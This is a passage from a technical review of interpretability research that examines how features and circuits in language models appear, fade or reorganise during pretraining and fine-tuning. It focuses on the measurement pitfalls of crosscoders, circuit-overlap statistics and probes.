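
Importance shifted from detectors for particular word endings to detectors for grammatical classes. Much of this shift happened after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy on agreement had already levelled off. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period. In BLOOM, early features were often specific to one language. For example, a detector for main verbs in English had a share of 0.78 at 6 billion tokens, 0.14 at 55 billion and 0.07 at 341 billion. Later checkpoints shared more features across languages.

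The trend has exceptions. Two of the features specific to Pythia's last checkpoint detect line breaks. In BLOOM, a detector for plural nouns in six languages also faded, with shares of 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03. The annotators could describe only one of the six features specific to BLOOM's last checkpoint. They examined only the ten most important features at each checkpoint.

To check the shares, the researchers removed the top features one at a time and compared the damage at pairs of checkpoints. The ranking of features by relative indirect effect correlated with the ranking by damage at 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. For the ranking by relative decoder norm, the correlations were lower, at 0.787 and 0.843. The norm is therefore a less accurate guide to which checkpoint relies on a feature for a given task, but it can be computed without choosing a task.

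### Reading the shares

Feature 11274 has shares of 0, 1 and 0, which means that all of its measured effect on agreement was at 4 billion tokens. This looks like a mechanism that formed and then disappeared, but the feature may also have been present at the other checkpoints, because the model could have represented multi-word nouns without using that representation to choose a verb.

A feature's indirect effect can change even when the feature itself does not, because the effect also depends on everything after the layer under study. He and colleagues give an example from the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into logits. After "The keys to the cabinet", a hidden state from an early Pythia checkpoint favours "is" with that checkpoint's unembedding but "are" with the final checkpoint's.

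Some shares of zero may also correspond to small nonzero effects, because Bayazit and colleagues set effects below 0.1 to zero. If they did so before computing the shares, effects of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 would become shares of 0, 1 and 0. The shares also don't reflect the direction of an effect. A feature that raises the right verb by 0.5 at one checkpoint and lowers it by 0.5 at the next has equal shares at both, even though its role has reversed.

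Shares can also fall when nothing has happened to the feature at the checkpoint in question. Take an invented feature with an effect of 0.3 at both of two checkpoints:

| Checkpoints compared | Effects | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.3, 0.3, 2.4 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |

Adding checkpoint C cuts B's share from 0.50 to 0.10, even though the effect at B is still 0.3. Within one row, a smaller share means a smaller effect, because the denominator is the same. Comparing shares across features or sets of checkpoints can mislead, so a report of a loss should also give the absolute effects.

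Feature 3852, the detector for "man", shows how much depends on the choice of checkpoints. From its shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, one can work out what each pair of checkpoints would have suggested:

| Checkpoints compared | Share of the later one | Apparent history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 billion | 0.02 | The feature disappeared |
| 4 and 286 billion | 0.98 | The feature is new |
| 1 and 286 billion | 0.47 | Almost nothing changed |

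A detector for "woman" dipped less sharply, with shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. A separate crosscoder fitted only to the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens gives some support for the decline. Its detectors for words starting with "man" and for "woman" also had most of their effect at the earlier checkpoint, with later shares of 0.10 and 0.28. The return is less certain, because in the crosscoder for 4 and 286 billion tokens, none of the top features that the annotators could describe detects either word.

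### How many features die

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, one small and one larger. Features already present in the random starting weights weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually decayed. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, and most of those lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

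That figure means more than it seems to, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66 percent) date from step 1,000 or later. A feature that forms at step 1,000 therefore has to last almost to the end of training to pass 60 percent. However, Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its decoder norm exceeded 0.3, so it could weaken considerably without counting as lost.

A feature can persist through training but become less important for a task. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the feature that contributed most to the smaller model's choice of verb changed during training, alternating among three features. One marks compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk", and the other two mark where such phrases end. This resembles the changes among attention heads in agreement circuits, but here the components are interpretable features.

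Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found much more feature death. They fitted separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints and four layers of two Pythia models, then matched features across checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature with no match counted as a death if it came from the earlier checkpoint and as a birth if it came from the later one. The totals below, in thousands, count each birth or death once for every token on which the feature fired, so features that fired on more tokens have more weight.

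| Training steps | Births, 160M model | Deaths, 160M model | Births, 410M model | Deaths, 410M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1,288 | 225 | 1,414 | 306 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 154 | 77 | 287 | 115 |
| 10,000–143,000 | 91 | 366 | 82 | 136 |

In the larger model, feature deaths fell from 306,000 in the first thousand steps to about 1,000 per thousand steps in the last period. These figures exaggerate the slowdown somewhat, because the later checkpoints are tens of thousands of steps apart and a feature that forms and dies between two of them is not counted. In both models, deaths outnumbered births after step 10,000.

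Broad features survived much better than narrow ones. In the smaller model, 43 percent of the features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6 percent of those with the least varied. Ablation suggests long-lived features also matter more. Removing 49 of them from the larger model raised its loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 nats for features with shorter histories that were similarly broad at the end of training. The difference was less clear in the smaller model (0.90 against 0.57 nats, with overlapping intervals), where nearly all the damage came from features for things like broken characters and text fragments, not from those with a readable meaning.

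A crosscoder describes all checkpoints with one list of feature strengths, which biases it toward finding that features persist. With separate autoencoders, any difference between two fits can make a feature seem to have disappeared, so the survival rate for narrow features is probably too low. Stecher and colleagues report that the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 percent across random seeds. A more direct control would be to fit two autoencoders to the same checkpoint and count the unmatched features, as Wilam did for neurons with two sets of prompts.

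The number of features that appear to be lost also depends on how features are matched across checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. Stecher and colleagues found that the firing patterns of long-lived features were largely settled by step 1,000, while their directions kept changing for most of training. Matching features by direction would therefore count many as lost around step 1,000, including features that kept firing on the same tokens.

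### Movement between layers

The crosscoders above each cover only one layer, so a feature that moves to another layer could be counted as lost. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed features across both layers and checkpoints in a 12-layer image classifier trained for 300 epochs. They fitted an autoencoder at each layer and checkpoint, then looked for each feature everywhere else, both by applying its original encoder to the other activations and by searching the other autoencoders for the feature with the most similar activations. They used the higher of the two scores.

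A feature counted as having migrated if the centre of the layers where it was detectable shifted by more than one layer. Few features moved towards deeper layers, 4 percent at the peak. More moved towards earlier layers, mainly in the first part of training, and the average shift was about 2.5 layers where this movement was strongest. Deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than shallow ones.

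For a crosscoder on a middle layer, a feature that moves to an earlier layer during training is less worrying than one that moves to a later layer. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total that later layers also receive, so a feature that starts to form earlier will often still be readable at the middle layer. A feature that moves later could disappear from the middle layer even though the model still uses it. How common this is in language models is unknown.

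The lifetimes in this study warrant some caution. Järve and colleagues considered a feature present wherever its score exceeded half of its best score elsewhere, so even a feature with only weak matches gets a lifetime and a location. Taking the best match among 960 candidates also produces some similarity by chance.

### Disappearances that the dictionary creates

The L1 penalty can make a weakened feature look extinct. Consider a feature that always fires at the same strength and doesn't overlap with others. If its true contribution to the activations at some checkpoint has size s, the crosscoder chooses the size c that minimises

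(s − c)² + λc

The best choice is c = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, a true size of 3 becomes 2, and a true size of 0.8 becomes 0. A feature that weakens from 3 to 0.8 between two checkpoints therefore has a relative decoder norm of 0 and seems to be gone, although more than a quarter of it remains. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

In latent decoupling, the dictionary spreads one concept over several entries. Suppose both checkpoints represent plural nouns in the same way. The crosscoder can use one entry for both checkpoints, or one entry that exists only at the earlier checkpoint and another that exists only at the later one. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because it adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately for each checkpoint. If the crosscoder uses two entries, one feature seems to disappear just as a similar one appears.

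Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with an L1 penalty, and some of their results fit this pattern. In OLMo, the annotators described both feature 675 and feature 10692 as detectors for regular plural nouns. At 4, 33 and 3,048 billion tokens, feature 675 has shares of 1, 0 and 0, and feature 10692 has shares of 0, 1 and 0. OLMo may have replaced one detector with another, or the dictionary may have split a single lasting detector into two features. The gap in the history of "man" could have a similar cause if other dictionary entries represented the feature at 4 billion tokens.

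Minder and colleagues measured how common these errors are by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In an L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model.

Matching features across separate autoencoders can also give misleading counts when a feature splits. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, always at the same strength, and the next dictionary divides those tokens equally among several narrower features. Each narrower feature has a correlation with the original of 0.69 if there are two of them, and 0.48 if there are four. With a cutoff of 0.5, a split into two counts as one survival and one birth, while a split into four counts as one death and four births, even though the model's activations could be identical in both cases.

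Dead dictionary units, which never fire on the test data, reflect unused space in the dictionary rather than a loss in the model. Bayazit and colleagues found fewer than 20 among 16,384 entries in most of their crosscoders, but 425 when they compared OLMo at 33 billion and 3,048 billion tokens. The results also depend on how often a feature must fire to count as alive. Stecher and colleagues set the minimum at 0.5 percent of their 20,000 tokens, or 100 tokens, so a feature that became more selective and went from firing on 120 tokens to 90 would no longer count.

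Sometimes the dictionary stops describing a layer. In the last layer of the smaller Pythia model, Stecher and colleagues counted 612 active features at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. This drop also inflates the number of features that appear to die late in the smaller model's training. The layer did change. Its largest activations shrank to about a seventh of their size, and its activity became concentrated in far fewer dimensions. But the count can't show how many features the model lost, because the dictionary fit the layer so badly. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much autoencoder training still gave only 38 active features.

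### Death rates that depend on the checkpoints

He et al. show most clearly that the choice of checkpoints can create or remove feature deaths. They applied a crosscoder to the unembedding, using it to reconstruct each token's row of weights. This needs only the saved weights, with no text to run through the model. They then sorted features by how their decoder norms changed, and called a feature early-decaying if it was strong near the start of training and much weaker later.

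In a billion-parameter Pythia model, 24.1 percent of features were early-decaying. When He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02 percent. In the original dictionary, 25.4 percent of features still counted as early-decaying over those same steps, so the fall was not simply due to the new dictionary missing the early decline. Including checkpoints near the random starting weights had changed which features the dictionary learned.

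Dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty had large effects too:

| Pythia model | Dictionary size | Penalty weight | Early-decaying | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 billion | 16,384 | 0.3 | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| 1 billion | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24.1% | 64.4% |
| 160 million | 8,192 | 0.4 | 43.2% | 1.2% |
| 160 million | 8,192 | 1.8 | 6.8% | 82.7% |

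Repeating a fit with another random seed changed the shares by only about one percentage point, so a death rate can be unreliable even when seeds agree. The timing of change was much more robust, with the strongest reorganisation falling between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. Crosscoders may therefore be better at showing when a model's features change than how many it loses.

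### Checking whether a feature is really gone

One remedy is to replace the crosscoder's L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it puts little pressure on weak directions to shrink to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because using two entries for one shared concept takes up two of the limited activations.

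In Gemma, this removed most of the false exclusives. Minder and colleagues tested the remaining ones by adding features to the base model's activations and running the modified activations through the later layers of the chat model. They used the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm in the chat model. Adding the top half of these closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few words of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that mattered. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues and of He and colleagues also avoid a plain L1 penalty. He and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong features, so it doesn't keep pushing them towards zero.

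Minder and colleagues' other remedy, latent scaling, can check a dictionary that already exists. Adapted to a feature that seems to have died between two checkpoints, it asks how much of the feature's old direction is still in the later activations. For each checkpoint c, the researcher finds the number β_c that minimises

Σ_x ‖β_c f_i(x) d_{i,early} − h_c(x)‖²

where h_c(x) is the checkpoint's activation on input x, and then computes β_late/β_early. A ratio near 0 supports the disappearance, while a ratio of 0.7 would mean that much of the feature is still there despite a decoder norm of zero. Repeating the calculation on separate parts of the activations shows what went wrong. If the feature turns up in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage, and if it turns up in the reconstruction, other entries have taken it over.

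However, latent scaling uses a feature's old direction, so it can miss a feature whose direction has changed. This matters little when a model's directions stay mostly the same, but it is a serious concern around step 1,000 of Pythia's training, where the ratio could be close to zero even for features that survived.

Some errors remain even with a better penalty. Minder and colleagues' crosscoders failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over full replies that part held at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the features did. A mechanism could persist there without appearing in the dictionary. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different inputs, because all checkpoints share the same feature strengths. A repurposed feature can therefore look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

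Fitting a linear probe at the later checkpoint to predict where the feature fired at the earlier one can cover some of these gaps. The probe can succeed even if the feature has changed direction, split, or ended up in the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. But for a feature that detects a single word, such as "man", the probe will nearly always succeed, because the activations carry information about the current word whether or not the feature survives. The result is informative only when compared with that of a probe fitted the same way at a checkpoint from before the feature formed.

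## Comparing whole circuits before and after training

A record of individual features doesn't show whether the components behind a behaviour still work together. To test that, researchers search for a circuit in the model before training, search again afterwards, and compare the two results in up to three ways:

- *Overlap* is the share of the old circuit's components that the second search finds again.
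- *Transfer* is the faithfulness of the old circuit inside the new model, as when Prakash and colleagues ran Llama's box-tracking heads in models fine-tuned on arithmetic.
- *Change in causal weight* is how much more or less each component affects the behaviour than it did before.

Circuit overlap is the easiest measure to compute but also the easiest to misread. A recent attempt to explain why some kinds of training cause less forgetting than others relies heavily on it.

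### Forgetting and distance from the original outputs

The attempt builds on evidence from models' outputs that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed example answers, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found this advantage when both methods performed equally well on a new task, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found it in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters.

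Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ_y π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to answer y. If the original model gives two answers 50 percent each and the trained model gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.51 nats. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in language models. In the classifier, changes in weights or activations explained at most 58 percent.

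The classifier shows why the two methods differ. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Supervised fine-tuning trained it on one arbitrary choice of correct labels, while reinforcement learning rewarded whichever correct label it already tended to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They note that nobody has yet explained what a large shift in outputs does inside the model to disrupt earlier abilities.

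### Circuits after two kinds of training

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for that explanation in circuits. They used the same source of science questions, the same six benchmarks for earlier abilities, and one of the same models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

To find a circuit, they learned a number m_h between 0 and 1, called a mask, for each attention head h. The model answers a chemistry question while each head's output is a mixture:

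ã_h = (1 − m_h) · a_h + m_h · a′_h

The first term comes from the question and the second from an altered version, such as one with the answer key swapped. Training adjusts the masks to make the altered version's answer likely, while a penalty on their sum keeps most of them from growing unnecessarily. Heads whose masks end up near 1 form the circuit.

The original model's circuit had 297 of the 576 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the search found a circuit of about 265 heads, which included 52 percent of the original 297. After reinforcement learning, it found about 296 heads, including 68 percent of the original 297. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more of the circuit than supervised fine-tuning does, and that this may help explain why it causes less forgetting.

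### How much overlap chance would produce

These circuits contain about half of all the heads, so even random circuits would overlap a lot. A random set of 265 of the 576 heads would retain about 46 percent of the original circuit.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Original heads retained | Expected by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 52% | 46% | 89% |
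| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 68% | 51% | almost 100% |

The fine-tuned model's circuit retained 6 points more than chance, or about 18 heads. The standard deviation for random sets of these sizes is about 2 points, so the overlap above chance is probably real but small. The other model exceeded chance by about 17 points. About 5 points of the 16-point gap in overlap between the two models come from the difference in circuit size.

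An overlap of 10 percent between small circuits can be much stronger evidence of continuity than an overlap of 52 percent between larger ones, because small circuits share fewer neurons by chance. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), circuits of 200 neurons shared 8 to 29 percent of their neurons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The smaller of the two models has about 131,000 candidate neurons, so two random sets of 200 would share less than one neuron on average. The real circuits in that model shared 17 to 39.

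Random selection is also a lenient baseline. If a search method tends to favour certain layers or heads regardless of what the model has learned, two circuits will overlap more than random sets for that reason alone. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found an extreme case when they compared an ordinary transformer with one trained with 75 percent of its weights held at zero. The two models' top ten heads had a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the similarity fell to 0.03.

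### What the comparison can't separate

Rojas Nunez and colleagues fine-tuned the original model, then applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, so the two trained models had different starting points. If the fine-tuned model had already lost about half of the circuit, reinforcement learning restored some of the missing heads rather than preserving them.

Their measurements of retention over time don't settle this. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, retention fell from 63.5 percent after one epoch to 59.0 percent after two under supervised fine-tuning, but rose from 69.8 to 72.5 percent under reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that continued reinforcement learning may restore circuit structure. However, they plot both runs as starting at 100 percent, which is inconsistent with the second run having started from a fine-tuned model.

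In their most surprising result, the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original outputs than the fine-tuned one, yet it retained more of both the circuit and the earlier abilities. The order of training also complicates this result, because a model that has gone through two rounds of training has more opportunity to move. The result seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but they measured KL divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the benchmarks for earlier abilities.

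The circuits and the forgetting they are meant to explain also involve different tasks. The circuits came from chemistry questions, which both models were learning to answer, while the forgetting concerned abilities such as common-sense reasoning and writing code. A head can drop out of the chemistry circuit and still contribute to those other tasks. The overlap therefore shows how much each kind of training reorganised the circuit for the new task, but only suggests what happened to the circuits for the old ones.

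### Faithfulness and causal weight

Faithfulness was 1.02 for the original model, 1.04 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.12 after reinforcement learning, so it did not distinguish the models. A value above 1 means the circuit performs better alone than the full model does, presumably because some of the excluded heads make the correct answer less likely.

These scores appear to describe each model's own circuit. If so, values near 1 show only that each search succeeded. A more informative test would run only the original 297 heads in each trained model. If they still reproduced that model's behaviour, the absence of some of them from its new circuit would not be evidence of a loss. The test would also need random sets of 297 heads as a control, because any half of a model's heads may do fairly well.

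The researchers measured the change in each head's causal weight by subtracting its mask in the original model from its mask in the trained one. They then checked whether training had changed the most necessary heads most. They found almost no correlation between a head's necessity and its change (−0.125 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 after reinforcement learning).

However, a mask is an imperfect measure of causal weight. If two heads carry the same information, the penalty favors selecting only one, and a small change elsewhere can switch which one is selected. One head's mask then falls and the other's rises, even though neither head has changed.

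They also measured the effect of the retained heads on the model's answers. Under reinforcement learning, this effect fell from 15.8 after the first epoch to 10.6 after the second, even though retention rose. A circuit can evidently regain heads while its influence on the answers declines.

### A comparison with stronger controls

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared much smaller circuits in three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. Some heads raise the probability of the answer in the prompt, and others raise the probability of the answer learned in training. The base models gave the false answer 65 to 87 percent of the time, and the tuned models gave it 22 to 37 percent of the time.

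The heads behind the decision mostly stayed the same. Of the ten heads that most favoured each answer, seven to nine were the same before and after tuning. Two random sets of ten heads would rarely share more than one.

They also tested the heads by ablation. Removing the five that most favoured the prompt made every model follow false statements less often, while removing five random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average. The drop was much smaller in the tuned models, but those models rarely followed false statements even before ablation, so the smaller drop does not by itself show that the heads lost causal weight. In Gemma, ablation lowered the rate by 0.83 from 0.87 before tuning and by 0.34 from 0.37 afterwards, a reduction of more than 90 percent both times. The proportional reduction fell somewhat in the other two models, from 46 to 38 percent in Llama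 and from 64 to 55 percent in Qwen.

Connections between components appeared less stable, and the result depended on how many the researchers counted. In Qwen, the Jaccard similarity was 0.67 for the ten most important connections, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues had fixed the cutoff at 50 in advance, so they could not choose one afterward to make the same scores show a preserved circuit or a rewired one.

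The study did not repeat the search on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the change in connections is noise. It also left patching between the models for future work. The ablations show that the same heads matter in both versions, but not that a head from one could do its job in the other.

### Continual pretraining on familiar text

Overlap can also fall when the new data closely resemble the old. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi's *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining three instruction-tuned models on about 9,000 Wikipedia articles. These were newer versions of articles in Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, so their content had changed more than their style.

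The researchers followed the circuit for factual recall in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, over ten epochs. At each epoch, they scored the connections on 16 prompts asking for a country's head of state and kept the 50,000 with the largest effects. The circuit's similarity to the original dropped sharply in the first epoch, when new connections replaced many old ones, and continued to decline. Dolma was the pretraining data for OLMo, another model in the study. Llama's training data are not public, so a match between them and Dolma is likely but not certain.

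Mousavi and colleagues interpret this as training repeatedly overwriting the paths for factual recall, which they suggest is why the models kept learning facts and losing them again. But their transfer test suggests that the old connections could still support recall, even though the search no longer ranked them highest. They ran the original circuit alone at later checkpoints and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most likely tokens. The circuit performed best in the last epochs, when its overlap with the newly found circuits was low.

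The evidence is limited either way because it comes from only sixteen prompts, three of which have the same answer, Charles III. The expected answers for Poland and Ireland are presidents who took office months after the articles' stated download date. The researchers ran the analysis five times with almost identical results, so the calculation is repeatable, but these runs don't show how much the circuit would change with other prompts.

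### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a model can have more than one circuit for the same task, so low overlap is not strong evidence of change. They studied literal copying, in which a sequence of unrelated words starts to repeat and the model must continue it, much as the induction circuit continues "Tobias" with "Wren". They extracted 75 circuits in five Pythia models, varying only how common the words were and which words they sampled.

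Even circuits extracted from the same model, using words from the same frequency range, differed considerably. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. For circuits of equal size, 0.39 means that each shares about 56 percent of its connections with the other. If a researcher had extracted one of them before fine-tuning and the other afterwards, the circuit would seem to have lost about 44 percent of its connections even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

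Circuits for rare and common words differed slightly more, which might suggest separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They identified the connections shared by all the circuits and those found for only one frequency range.
2. They added the connections specific to one range to the shared ones, and measured how much this improved copying of words from that range.
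3. They measured the improvement on words from the other ranges.

The improvement on other ranges was 81 to 97 percent as large, so the supposedly specific connections helped with copying in general. Only 1 to 2 percent of them appeared in every repeated search, but a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in all but the smallest model.

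Such a result could also mean that the tests can't detect real differences. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the same tests detected differences in both circuits and functions.

These experiments show that overlap between circuits from different checkpoints needs to be compared with overlap between repeated searches, the same noise check that Wilam applied to neurons. Because the experiments varied the input to a fixed model, they don't show that circuits found before and after training are equivalent.

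A high similarity score between repeated extractions can also mislead. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from one model, groups of connections had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. The sets were so large that almost any two would have scored high.

The results of transfer tests depend on how strictly the tests isolate the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections rejected during the circuit search. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An old circuit could therefore seem to work in a new model because the test included connections that the circuit was missing.

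### Backups that change a head's apparent weight

Comparisons of causal weight also have to account for backup heads, which partly compensate when a main head fails. Researchers call this form of self-repair the Hydra effect.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's logit and head B adds 0.5, but B's contribution rises to 2.5 when A is ablated. Ablating A then lowers that logit by only 1. If further training stops B from compensating, ablating A lowers it by 3. A's causal weight seems to have tripled, although A does the same thing as before. The model has lost redundancy, which would not affect its normal answers much.

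Conversely, A can look less important without having weakened if B becomes a better backup during training. Ablating A and B together distinguishes these cases from a real change in A. So does measuring A's direct contribution to the output while holding the later heads at their normal activations, because those heads then can't compensate.

A search on the intact model can miss backups because they contribute little until another component fails, so a backup's absence from a circuit doesn't mean that the model has lost it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used further training to obtain a smaller version of GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects. The smaller circuit kept all three main name movers but lacked three of the eight known backup name movers.

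### Circuits that shrink without losing their function

Senthil Kumar's circuit was smaller because the method is designed to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Each round ranks the connections by their effect and cuts up to 30 percent of them, starting with the weakest. It then trains a small adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. The method keeps a cut only if task accuracy and the model's general performance on text both stay within 5 percent of their starting levels.

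Across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by a standard search of the unchanged model. Repeating the procedure without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so better searching alone does not explain the reduction. Ordinary fine-tuning also roughly halved circuit size.

The small circuits consisted mostly of connections that had already been important. In the median case, a standard circuit from the original model contained all of the small circuit's connections, but 8 percent of the connections in a random set of the same size. Senthil Kumar cautions that this doesn't prove the computation stayed the same, since the weights changed.

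When a circuit condenses, the usual measure of retention drops even if the behaviour still works. If a circuit of 400 connections shrinks to 50 of the same connections, retention is only 12.5 percent, although the share of the new circuit that was already in the old one is 100 percent. Reporting both figures distinguishes shrinking from replacement.

This second figure can be calculated from the published numbers for Rojas Nunez and colleagues' models. After supervised fine-tuning, about 58 percent of the heads in the new circuit came from the original one, and after reinforcement learning about 68 percent did. A random selection of heads, of any size, would average 52 percent. The researchers describe supervised fine-tuning as compressing the circuit, but compression can't explain most of the difference between the circuits, because about 143 heads left and about 111 others joined.

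### Controls that would settle the question

Whether those 143 heads represent a lost mechanism, a changed one or a different selection from the same redundant set is still open. Several additions to the experiment would help to decide:

- *Repeated searches.* Extract each model's circuit several times with different questions. If two searches of the original model share only about 70 percent of their heads, the result for reinforcement learning is no evidence of change.
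- *Transfer in both directions.* Run the original circuit in each trained model and each new circuit in the original model, keeping only the selected components, and compare them with random circuits that have the same number of heads in each layer.
- *Joint ablation.* In the trained model, remove the heads that left the circuit, first alone and then together with possible backups. If even the joint ablation does no more damage than removing random heads, the model no longer depends on them.
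- *Circuits for the forgotten abilities.* Repeat the comparison on the benchmarks where performance fell. A circuit for chemistry questions can't show what happened to the one for common-sense reasoning.
- *Matched training.* Start both methods from the original model and compare checkpoints with equal scores on the new task. A third run should continue supervised fine-tuning from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, for as many steps, to show whether the missing heads return with any further training.

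A failed transfer would still need a follow-up test, because the original heads may have stopped performing their function, or they may perform it in a form that only the new model's other components can use. Copying activations from the original model into the new one, one group of heads at a time, can narrow down the explanation, as it did for the box-tracking circuit.

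## Tracking internal loss during a run that has no end

The controls for comparing circuits require both the original model and a finished one. A developer who keeps updating a model never has a finished one and must judge from the latest checkpoint whether a mechanism is fading. Accuracy alone can't show this, so the developer also needs internal measurements, each of which can mislead in a different way.

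### Readable but unused

Linear probes need the least compute of any internal measurement. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) showed that forgetting in a network's behaviour and change in its representations do not always occur together.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) demonstrate this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a network small enough to trace every contribution. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions on the same axis. The researchers froze the compressing half and trained the other half to stop reconstructing B. They scored detection by how often an input with B ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The score for B's output fell to 0.50, but a linear probe on the four numbers still scored 0.87. Restoring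 a single parameter, the bias of B's output, brought the output's score back to 0.82.

They then unfroze the compressing half and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, although the loss didn't include B's output. In a parallel run where B never occurred in the inputs, its contribution didn't change. Training had removed B because it interfered with the reconstruction of other features. A mechanism may therefore be at more risk when the new data still contains its inputs but the loss no longer depends on its output than when the new data doesn't contain those inputs.

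After this second stage, the linear probe had fallen to 0.51, while a more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.72. Adding a little noise to the four numbers lowered the flexible probe's score to 0.51 too. So a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, but the traces a flexible probe picks up may be too faint to be of much use to the model.

Recovery tests also need inputs that lack the feature, because a higher output alone can be mistaken for recovery. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the suppressed score for B with its absolute value, the output rose most on inputs where only A was present, and detection of B was worse than guessing.

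### Relearning against a model that never knew

A relearning test needs a comparison with a model that never had the ability, because some things are quick to learn anyway.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made that comparison for speech recognition. They trained models on one language and switched abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9 percent, close to the 25.4 percent the model scored with scrambled audio. That test combined the current audio-processing layers with the old German output layers, so part of the drop may reflect representations that had moved.

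When retrained on German, these models reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training on German rather than from having first learned a related language. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the first four of the 12 audio-processing layers with those of a French-only model.

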